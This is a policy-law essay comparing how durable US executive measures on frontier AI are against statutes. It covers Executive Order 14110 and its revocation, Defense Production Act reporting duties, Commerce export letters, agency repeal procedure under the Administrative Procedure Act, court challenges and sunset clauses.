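# How durable are frontier AI rules made by the US executive, compared with rules enacted by statute?

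## What durability means for a rule on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers often identify them by the computing power used to train them. Since 2023 the US government has tried several ways to impose duties on the companies that build these models, including reports to the Commerce Department, limits on foreign access and government review before release. It has relied on existing authority, meaning power that a statute already in force gives the president or an agency, and that officials apply to AI without a new act of Congress. California, New York and the European Union have instead passed laws to impose duties on these companies. Each law creates a statutory regime, in which legislators wrote the main content of the duties into the text.

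Executive rules can be expected to be quicker to make and undo than statutes, but how true this is depends on which legal instrument officials use and on what "durable" means.

### How a developer comes under a duty

Four institutions make, apply and review federal rules. Congress passes statutes, which become law if the president signs them or Congress overrides a veto. The president directs the executive branch. Its agencies, such as the Commerce Department, apply the statutes to particular firms and write the detailed rules. Courts decide whether any of the other three has exceeded its powers, but only when someone with a right to sue brings a case.

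Congress can bind a developer most directly with a statute that sets out the duty itself, such as publishing a safety plan or paying a penalty. Often, however, it sets a goal and leaves an agency to define the duty by regulation. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, describe the usual procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. That rule has the force of law and binds both the agency and the firms. An agency with "good cause" to hurry can issue an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before or during the public comment period.

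An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. No statute gives the president a general power to issue one. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the Constitution or on an act of Congress, and few domestic orders rest on the Constitution alone (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). In the leading case, *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down an order by President Truman because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Truman had told the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, to keep them running through a strike during the Korean War. Courts still use Justice Jackson's scale from that case, in which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

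An executive order on frontier AI reaches a private company indirectly. The president tells an agency to act, and the agency needs a statute that lets it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, reached developers through an agency's statutory power to collect information from industry.

The Commerce Department can also bind a single company by letter. Under the export regulations, its Bureau of Industry and Security may send a firm an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The bureau takes no public comment, and the requirement can apply at once. On 26 August 2022, the bureau told the chip designer Nvidia that exports of certain chips to China and Russia needed a licence, effective immediately, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The bureau issued its general rule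 on chip exports six weeks later. Such letters can cover previously uncontrolled items (Export Compliance Daily, 2023), and a recipient that goes ahead without the licence violates the export regulations (Venable, 2024). In June 2026 the department used its export powers on AI models themselves for the first time. It gave Anthropic, the developer of Claude, 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

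Finally, a company can make a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026, six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, likewise invites developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) finds no legally enforceable punishment for a firm that departs from the order's framework. The administration had not published that framework by October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models it covers.

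Voluntary commitments can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a firm that advertises a safeguard and then quietly drops it may face liability under a law that wasn't written for AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to check their voluntary commitments against what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and this risk is one reason to take that advice seriously.

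### Old general powers and new specific ones

All of these instruments except the promise rest on a statute. Most "executive" rules on AI are therefore statutory too, although Congress usually passed the underlying law for another purpose. The important comparison is between old, general powers and new, specific ones.

The Defense Production Act is the best example of an old one. Congress passed it in 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Its section 705 lets the president gather information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the Commerce Department had used it mostly for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. The Institute for Law and AI lists several more candidates, each with a gap in it:

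- Export controls cover software and data as well as goods, but generally stop at anything a developer has published openly.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions with a foreign element once the president has declared an emergency. It exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that make the model work) fall under the exemption.
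- Procurement law lets the president attach conditions to federal contracts, which a developer can escape by turning down federal money.

The Institute concludes that such powers could not support a full licensing regime. Analysts also disagree about individual statutes. The Institute counts the emergency powers act among the promising ones, whereas a Lawfare analysis of whether a president could order the vetting of models set it aside fairly quickly. The two addressed slightly different questions, since the Institute also considered merely tracking who trains which models, but a developer's lawyers would still find room to contest a rule based on the act. A new statute that names frontier developers and spells out their duties removes most of the doubt about statutory authority, though it could still face constitutional objections.

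Whether a duty is in an executive order or a statute also determines what remains after officials remove it. A president who withdraws an order that relied on the Defense Production Act leaves the Act in place, so a successor can use it again. If Congress repeals a law that created duties for AI developers, it removes both the duties and the legal power behind them.

Old powers can expire, however. Most of the Defense Production Act ends on a set date unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension of only eight months, from 30 January to 30 September 2026. New statutes can also leave decisions to agencies. If Congress passed a frontier AI law but let an agency choose the computing threshold, the threshold would be about as easy to change as any other regulation.

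### Four things "durable" can mean

In the simplest sense, a rule is durable if its text stays on the books. Even a weak text has some durability in this sense, because a later president must act to remove it. In 2008 a counsellor to President George W. Bush, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, described one order as something "future presidents have to repeal or live with".

A second meaning of durability is that the government enforces the duty. Enforcement takes staff, money and willingness, and it can fail if any of these is lacking, even when the rule's text is unchanged. Congress can cause this deliberately by forbidding an agency to spend money on carrying out a rule.

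Durability can also refer to lasting compliance, meaning that firms keep testing, reporting or restricting access after the duty has ended. The final meaning is renewal, the government's ability to impose the duty again after a reversal.

A rule can stay on the books after the government stops enforcing it. The Commerce Department set aside the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation on exports of advanced chips and model weights, in May 2025 but formally repealed it only in November 2026. For about eighteen months, the rule remained in force but was not enforced. The text still mattered during that time, because an agency can generally resume enforcement without writing a new rule, and a cautious exporter has to allow for that. Officials choose this route because it avoids the procedure that other ways of pausing a rule require. Bowers and Sheffner report that courts have typically held that suspending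 a published rule's effective date or compliance deadlines requires the same public procedure as changing the rule. An agency can announce that it will not enforce a rule without going through that procedure, because the announcement leaves the text unchanged.

In the opposite case, a rule is repealed but the practices it required continue. Suppose an order requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the next president withdraws it. The developers may keep testing because they have already hired the testers, or because customers want the results. They may also keep testing because California requires something similar, in which case it would be a mistake to credit the withdrawn order. Lasting compliance is the hardest of the four to measure because one has to guess what firms would be doing if the rule had never existed.

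Government offices can also outlast executive orders. The Trump administration rescinded the earlier orders on AI oversight but, according to the Federation of American Scientists, restructured the federal AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses on security rather than safety. In Executive Order 14409, issued a little over sixteen months into his term, the president asked developers for early access to their models, reviving as a request much of what the government had once demanded.

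A rule whose text is short-lived can still affect conduct if officials are able to renew it. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June 2026, eighteen days after imposing them. Judged by its text, the rule was very short-lived, and HSF Kramer warn that such company-specific requirements are volatile and open to sudden reversal. But the department kept the power to reimpose the controls at any time. In the same weeks OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, is certain that the company had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. HSF Kramer conclude more generally that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the "voluntary" review. The evidence about OpenAI's motive is circumstantial, and the company may have had its own reasons for a slow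 launch. If Anthropic's treatment did influence OpenAI, though, a power that officials can use again at any moment shapes conduct even while no order is in force, and a count of surviving texts would miss that effect.

### Who can undo what

A duty on a frontier developer can end, or stop mattering, by any of these routes:

- Revocation: a president withdraws an executive order.
- Formal repeal: an agency publishes a rule that removes a regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations.
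- Non-enforcement: officials decline to apply a rule or statute that remains legally in place.
- Disapproval resolution: Congress voids a rule under the Congressional Review Act and bars one that is substantially the same.
- Court ruling: a judge blocks the measure or strikes it down.
- Amendment or repeal of a statute: legislators change or remove their own law.
- Sunset: a law or power reaches its end date without renewal.
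- Preemption: federal law displaces state law.

The speeds below are orders of magnitude, and litigation can stretch most of them.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Procedure | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Congress | Amendment or repeal, with the president's signature or over a veto | Months to years |
| Federal statute | Congress, by inaction | Sunset clause, if the statute has one | On the set date |
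| Federal statute | Courts | Ruling that it violates the Constitution | Weeks for a temporary block, years for a final answer |
| Federal statute | President or agency | Non-enforcement | Days |
| Regulation | The agency | Formal repeal, usually with public comment and stated reasons | Months to years |
| Regulation | The agency | Non-enforcement | Days |
| Regulation | Congress | Disapproval resolution, ordinary statute or funding bar | Weeks to years |
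| Regulation | Courts | Ruling that the agency exceeded its statute or skipped a required step | Weeks to years |
| Executive order | The same or a later president | Revocation by a new order | A day |
| Executive order | Congress | Statute, where the order rests on power that Congress delegated | Months to years |
| Executive order | Courts | Suit against the officials who carry it out | Weeks to years |
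| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | Withdrawal or a new letter | Hours to weeks |
| Is-informed letter | Courts | Suit challenging the department's authority | Weeks to years |
| Voluntary commitment | The firm | Withdrawal or neglect | At once |
| State statute | State legislature | Amendment or repeal | Months to years |
| State statute | Congress | Preemption | Months to years |
| State statute | Courts | Ruling that it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law | Weeks to years |

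A measure can also move between rows. If an agency has already turned an executive order into a regulation, the next president can revoke the order, but the agency must still repeal the regulation. Congress can go further and write an order into statute, or ratify it after the fact. Richards gives the example of a petroleum reserve that President Harding created in Alaska by order in 1923. Harding's authority to include land under water was doubtful, but the Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress had ratified the order in the Alaska Statehood Act.

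The quickest way to weaken a federal statute or regulation is to stop enforcing it. A president cannot change a statute's text alone, but still directs the officials who enforce it, unless Congress also gives that job to others, such as state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. State laws already have this protection because state officials enforce them, and a president who wants them overturned has to persuade Congress or a court.

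## Revoking a presidential order: Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The order had been in force for 448 days. For most of that time, it was the only federal measure that required frontier AI developers to tell the government what they were building.

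### How a president revokes an order

A president revokes an executive order by signing another one that names it. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with Executive Order 14148, which listed 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the AI order was item (ggg), the 59th on the list. Trump introduced the list with a general complaint about the previous administration and gave no reasons specific to AI.

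The law did not require the president to give notice, take comments or explain his reasons before revoking Executive Order 14110. The Administrative Procedure Act imposes those duties on agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency. A president normally has to publish an order in the Federal Register, but can sign it first. Companies, researchers and members of Congress who wanted to keep Order 14110 had no right to be heard.

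There may be exceptions where Congress has let presidents take an action but not reverse it. In 2019 a federal judge in Alaska ruled that President Trump could not reopen Arctic waters that President Obama had closed to oil drilling, because the statute let presidents withdraw such waters from leasing but did not mention reopening them. An appeals court vacated the ruling as moot in 2021, after President Biden had restored the closure, so the question remains unsettled. The same argument would not have protected the AI order, because the Defense Production Act lets the president decide whether to collect information, which includes deciding to stop.

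### What developers had to report

Most of the order was instructions to agencies about their own work. Section 4.2 was the part that applied to private companies. In it, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to the version it gave users.

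The department was to collect four kinds of information on a continuing basis:

- current and planned training of such models, with the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, meaning tests in which staff or outsiders try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response;
- the location and total computing power of any very large computing cluster, which its owner had to report even if it trained no models itself.

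The government planned to write a common standard for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence people or events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run tests, pass them, or wait for permission before releasing a model.

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before a model exists, so Biden set numerical thresholds to use until the Commerce Department chose its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, if the machines were in one data centre and connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

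A cluster at the order's reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of the maximum, so reaching it would take roughly a month. The model threshold was high for its time. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. They did not place any model released while the order was in force clearly above it, so the duty to report plans probably mattered more than the duty to report test results.

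Biden's lawyers had to connect all this to a law about industrial production. They said the purpose was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. Infrastructure mattered legally because the Act defines "national defense" to include protecting and restoring it. Congress added those words in an earlier reauthorisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The same report describes the power to collect information as covering whatever the president finds necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Critics argued that Congress had meant that power for checking whether industry could supply the armed forces, and that Biden was using it to supervise a commercial technology. No court ruled on the argument before the order ended,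 so a future president who used the power in the same way would face the same doubt.

### Survey first, regulation later

The Commerce Department began with a survey sent directly to companies. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey that year. The government therefore very likely collected some reports. Information on how many it received, who sent them and how complete they were is not public, which is normal because the Act keeps such information confidential in most cases.

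On 11 September 2024 the bureau published a proposed regulation that would have made the survey routine by adding the new duties to its existing rules on surveys of defence industries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024)). Covered companies would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The reports would have covered current work and work planned for the following six months. The bureau kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It expected the rule to apply to no more than about fifteen companies. In a press release, the Bureau of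 Industry and Security (2024) said it needed to know that advanced models could withstand cyberattacks and offered little scope for misuse by foreign adversaries or others.

By then the order was more than ten months old. The public had until October to comment, the presidential election was on 5 November, and Trump took office 131 days after the proposal appeared. The bureau never issued a final rule. Had officials begun with a regulation instead of a survey, they might have finished it, but they would have waited longer for their first information. The survey left nothing in the Code of Federal Regulations that a successor would have had to repeal.

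### What ended and what remained

Revoking Order 14110 withdrew Biden's instructions to the agencies but did not automatically cancel what they had already done in response. Trump addressed those actions in a further order three days later, on 23 January (Federal Register, 2025). In section 5, he told his advisers to immediately review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under the revoked order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind, as far as the law allowed, any that conflicted with his new policy of promoting American dominance in AI. Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies on the president's behalf, 60 days to revise its guidance on the government's own use of AI.

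| Product of Order 14110 | Immediate effect of revocation | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to make developers and cluster owners report | Ended | In 2026 Trump invited firms to share models voluntarily |
| White House AI Council | Ended | The new administration relied on its own advisers |
| Proposed reporting regulation | Lost the instruction behind it | Commerce never issued a final rule |
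| Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | None | The budget office replaced it in April 2025 and kept much of its structure |
| Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | None | Trump ordered its revision or replacement in May 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | None | Commerce renamed and redirected it in June 2025 |
| Technical guidance on generative AI | None | It remained available for voluntary use |

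The order's duties on private companies were its most fragile part. They depended on a continuing instruction to the Commerce Department to demand reports, and once Trump withdrew that instruction, no regulation required companies to report.

The guidance on agencies' own use of AI lasted better. In a March 2024 memorandum, Biden's budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI systems, and take precautions with systems that could affect people's safety or rights. Trump's budget office replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025. The new version put more weight on rapid adoption and used a single category, "high-impact" AI, in place of "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. It kept the chief AI officers, the published lists and a set of minimum precautions. This was partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required guidance of this kind, so a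 president could rewrite it but could not lawfully eliminate it. Congress had also separately required agencies to list their AI systems.

The AI Safety Institute also survived, partly because Biden's order had not created it by name. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, to write guidance on testing, and the department set up the institute there in November 2023 to do much of this work. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute's staff test models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the order's reporting duty, so the institute could continue working after the revocation. But it had no statute of its own, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was able to rename it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 without a vote in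 Congress. Its staff were to concentrate on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, act as industry's main contact for testing, and oppose burdensome regulation of American companies abroad.

CAISI is a good example of lasting capacity, because the government kept people who know how to test frontier models. It is much weaker evidence that Biden's rule lasted, because its staff work with developers by agreement, whereas section 4.2 of the order required companies to share information even if they preferred not to.

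Revoking Biden's Order 14110 removed only part of the basis for one Commerce Department proposal. In January 2024 Commerce had proposed that American cloud-computing companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. The proposal also drew on Order 13984, which Trump himself had signed on the last full day of his first term. An agency that wants its work to survive a change of president can base it partly on an older order, preferably one from the other party.

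### The statute behind the order

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so Trump could have required the reports again with a new order the next day. The bureau still sends out surveys. In November 2026 it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence. The news site Newsroom America lists that survey under the Act.

The Act returned to AI policy in February 2026, when it featured in a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic, whose chief executive had objected to unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Supporters of Biden's order had seen the Act as a tool for overseeing developers, but a year after the order was revoked, the government was considering it in a dispute over what the military could do with a developer's model.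 An old, general power thus remains available to later presidents, who may use it for quite different purposes.

Congress decides how long the Act's powers remain available, because the Act has always had a sunset clause. In 1953 Congress let four of the original seven titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress has extended the rest at least 53 times, by the Congressional Research Service's count, but has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, including from October 1990 to August 1991.

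The other lapse came after the revocation of Order 14110. A long extension from 2018 ran out on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not renew the Act until November, and then only to 30 January 2026. The annual defence act of December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap spending law then extended it to 11 December 2026. Its clause extending the Act appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, between extensions for a food-aid programme and for chemical-safety fees. The stopgap passed by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, and became law on 2 September (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

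According to the Congressional Research Service, the only provisions of the Act that never expire are sections 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The power to collect information (section 705 of the Act, codified as section 4555) is not among them, so the legal basis for Biden's reporting duty will end on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

Another extension is likely, given the record, but it could also change what a president can do with the Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to renew the Act until September 2031, although the bill had no Senate companion by mid-August. It would keep the power to collect information and raise the maximum fine for refusing from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still negligible for a company that spends billions on computing. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including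 AI, within the committee that coordinates use of the Act. The bill would narrow a separate power, so that the government could make companies put its contracts first only in declared emergencies and disasters.

Order 14110 had no end date, but a president revoked it in a day. Most of what Congress kept of the Act in 1953 still exists, even though the Act has had end dates for more than seventy years. A law with a sunset clause lasts only if Congress keeps renewing it, which Congress can do many times if the law has enough supporters.

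### How long executive orders last

Order 14110 was unusually short-lived for an order of its importance, but orders can last for decades. Biden's order itself drew on two earlier orders that had survived presidents of the other party. It took its definition of the intelligence community from an order Reagan signed in 1981, and it relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared by order in 2015.

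In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied when presidents revoke executive orders, using orders issued between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an order still in force will be revoked in the next period and relates that risk to conditions at the time. This method includes orders that were still in force when the data ended, which an average of completed lifespans would leave out. Thrower found that an order's survival depends on both the politics of the period when it was issued and current politics. In particular, presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors who were ideologically distant from them.

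These results fit Order 14110 well. The other party won the presidency in the next election, and Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order. The study is less reliable for estimating the exact risk that a new AI order would be revoked. Its sample includes many routine administrative orders that no successor had a reason to attack, so the average order is safer than a prominent one. The sample also ends in 2013, before Biden and Trump each began a term by revoking a batch of the other's orders.

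Three other orders on AI offer a small comparison. Trump signed one in February 2019 on American leadership in AI and another in December 2020 on trustworthy AI in government. Biden left both in place throughout his term, and his officials built on the second. In January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to make federal land available for AI data centres. Trump did not revoke it on his first day, but did so that July, 190 days after Biden signed it, through his own order to speed up data-centre construction.

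Four orders are too few to establish a statistical pattern, but two of them survived a change of party, so such a change does not automatically end an AI order. Those two mainly covered how the government should conduct its own research and use its own systems, whereas Order 14110 placed duties on companies and had become a campaign issue. Orders that constrain developers more are likely to attract more opposition, so the orders that matter most for frontier AI may well be less durable than executive orders in general.

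### Would a finished regulation have outlived the order?

If the bureau had issued its final reporting rule in December 2024, the rule would almost certainly have remained in force after the order was revoked. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, and a 2012 Obama order that Trump did not revoke also delegated authority to Commerce to survey industry. The bureau would have had to repeal the rule separately and be ready to justify the repeal in court.

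That protection would have been somewhat weaker than usual. The Defense Production Act exempts regulations made under it from the ordinary rulemaking procedure and substitutes a simpler one, which requires publication and at least 30 days for public comment. A determined administration could have completed that procedure within a few months. The new Congress could also have passed a resolution disapproving a rule finished so late in Biden's term. If the rule had not taken effect by 20 January, officials could have tried to postpone it under the freeze on new regulations that Trump announced that day.

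The reports would probably have stopped before the rule was repealed. The bureau that required them would have had to read them, follow up on missing answers and refer refusals for prosecution. Its leaders now worked for a president who had called for less regulation of AI. Trump's order of 23 January told agencies to use any available exemptions while they worked on permanent changes. Some companies might have kept filing to be safe, as cautious exporters had reason to keep complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Others would have had little reason to file, because the maximum fine was small and the administration did not want the information.

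A finished regulation would have mattered most if the government later changed its mind. If the bureau had stopped enforcing the rule without repealing it, officials could have resumed collecting reports in 2026, when the White House became interested in frontier models again, without drafting anything new. But the Act would have had to be in force. Under the proposed timetable, one quarterly report would have been due in mid-October 2025, during the weeks when Congress had let the Act lapse.

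## What an agency must do to repeal its own regulation

A finished regulation is harder to undo than an executive order because, under the Administrative Procedure Act, a repeal is itself a rule. The agency must propose the repeal, take comments and explain its decision. A new administration can drop a rule that is still a proposal, but repealing a final rule requires the full procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit (2025), which hears many cases against federal agencies, held that a rule ordinarily becomes final when the Office of the Federal Register makes it available for public inspection. That can happen before formal publication, so a rule finished in a president's last days may require the full repeal procedure even if it has not yet been published.

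### Reasons that a court will accept

The leading case on repeal is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned car safety. In 1977 the Carter administration required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration rescinded the requirement in 1981, reasoning that most manufacturers would choose belts that passengers could easily detach. The Supreme Court rejected the industry's argument that judges should review a repeal as lightly as a refusal to make a rule. It held that rescinding a safety standard is subject to the same "arbitrary and capricious" test as making one. To pass, an agency must examine the relevant data and give a rational explanation that connects the facts to its choice.

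Pierce (2026) explains that the Reagan officials failed this test because they ignored an alternative to rescission and relied on a finding that the evidence contradicted. The alternative was to require airbags and stop accepting detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues dissented in part, arguing that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise its rules. Even on Rehnquist's view, the new officials would have had to reappraise the rule. The government issued a new version of the requirement in 1984.

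A later case, *FCC v. Fox* (2009), made it easier to change course. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on air, then began to treat them as indecent, and the Supreme Court upheld the change. An agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position and has good reasons, and the statute must allow the new policy. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It may have to give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy.

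In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled against an agency partly because it had not considered people's reliance on an existing policy. The case concerned a programme that protected from deportation certain immigrants who had arrived as children. About 700,000 people had used it, according to the Court's opinion. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2017 because the attorney general considered it unlawful. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this decision was arbitrary. Officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while withdrawing work permits and other benefits. They had also failed to weigh the interests of people who had begun degrees, careers and businesses in reliance on the programme. The Court did not say that these interests had to prevail, and the agency could have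 ended the programme with a better-explained decision.

When an agency repeals a frontier AI rule, its earlier findings will probably matter more than people's reliance on the rule. If the Commerce Department had formally found that advanced models could help amateurs make biological weapons, its new leaders would have to explain why the finding was wrong or no longer justified the rule. Few people make plans that depend on a company's reports to the government, although a firm that had built a business on testing models for compliance could object that it had relied on the rule.

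### How often hurried repeals fail

During Trump's first term, agencies lost most of the legal challenges to their policy changes. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) followed 278 challenges to executive agency actions, of which the government won 65, or 23%. Earlier studies had put the usual win rate at around 70%. The government won 13 of 79 cases (16%) over deregulation, which Davis Noll defined as any action that reduces regulatory requirements. It won 6% of cases over rules that only delayed other rules.

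These percentages depend on which cases are counted. Davis Noll counted an action that an agency withdrew after a lawsuit as a loss, but leaving those cases out raises the overall win rate only to 26%. The study also excluded suits that courts dismissed without deciding whether the agency had followed the law, for instance because the plaintiff had sued in the wrong court. Agencies keep their policies after many such dismissals, so challenged actions survived somewhat more often than the percentages indicate. Partisan judging explains only part of the record, since the government won just 45% of decided cases before judges appointed by Republican presidents.

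A larger problem is that studies of lawsuits leave out rules that nobody challenged. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, covers all the major rules (broadly, those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million) that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of Trump's first term. Opponents challenged only about a fifth of them, and 28% of those issued by the first Trump administration. Fewer than a third of that administration's rules that courts decided on survived intact. These figures cover new rules as well as repeals, but they suggest that agency actions often survive mainly because nobody sues.

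In April 2025, the Energy Department repealed a rule on the water flow of shower heads without taking public comment, and gave no reason except that the president had ordered the repeal. According to *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026), nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all shower heads already met the standard. An AI reporting rule might be almost as easy to repeal without a lawsuit. The companies would be glad to stop filing reports. To sue, researchers who wanted the government to have the information would need to show that its loss had injured them, which might be difficult.

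### Shortcuts around the procedure

An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that these steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts have treated this exception as an emergency measure. In the White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* of 9 April 2025, Trump listed ten Supreme Court decisions and ordered agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without notice and comment where the exception allowed. He argued that enforcing an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when the law requires a repeal.

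The weakness of this argument is that the agency itself decides that its rule is unlawful, and public comments are one way to test that judgment. Comments would serve no purpose if a court had already struck down the rule, but the White House told agencies to act on their own "current view" of the law, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules*. The foundation favours deregulation, yet it warned agencies to use this "alluring shortcut" only in the rarest circumstances. One defence of the memorandum, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, is that the good-cause exception has always been available when delay would harm the public interest, and that following the law is an agency's first duty. Hart-Curran and Kranz found few agencies relying on the theory so far.

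Agencies have used interim final rules more often. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency used one to delay emissions deadlines for iron and steel plants. Environmental groups sued, but in December, after taking comments, the agency replaced the interim rule with a final one. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule because by then the court could provide "no meaningful relief". The companies therefore had about five months of delay under a rule that no court found lawful.

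This tactic may not work. In another case, the D.C. Circuit (2025) found that challengers to an interim rule on commercial driving licences would probably win because the agency lacked good cause. An agency also needs statutory authority to postpone a rule. In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the same court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it had "inherent authority" to suspend a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency postpone a rule's effective date while a court reviews the rule, but several judges have held that this power ends once the date has passed.

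An agency can also ask a court to void its rule. In November 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency told the D.C. Circuit that the agency's 2024 limit on fine-particle pollution was unlawful and asked the judges to void it. A year earlier, its lawyers had defended the limit before the same court. The request was still pending in mid-2026. By then, the D.C. Circuit had refused a similar request about drinking water, and the Eighth Circuit had refused one from the Securities and Exchange Commission. An agency can make the more modest request that the court pause the lawsuit, but the rule normally stays in force during the pause.

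### When a court ends the rule

Courts can also strike down a rule the agency wants to keep. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against efficiency standards for cooking appliances that Biden's Energy Department had issued in 2024 without advance notice. A president who dislikes an inherited rule may only need to stop defending it against its opponents' lawsuit.

An agency that loses because it skipped a step can take that step and issue the rule again. If a court finds that the statute never authorised the rule, only Congress can fix the problem. Davis Noll found 117 losses on statutory grounds and 26 for failures of notice and comment. Statutory losses matter for AI rules that rest on old, general powers because, under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts look for clear authority from Congress when an agency claims a new and transformative power of vast economic and political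 importance. A frontier model licensing system based on the Defense Production Act would be much more exposed to that objection than a survey.

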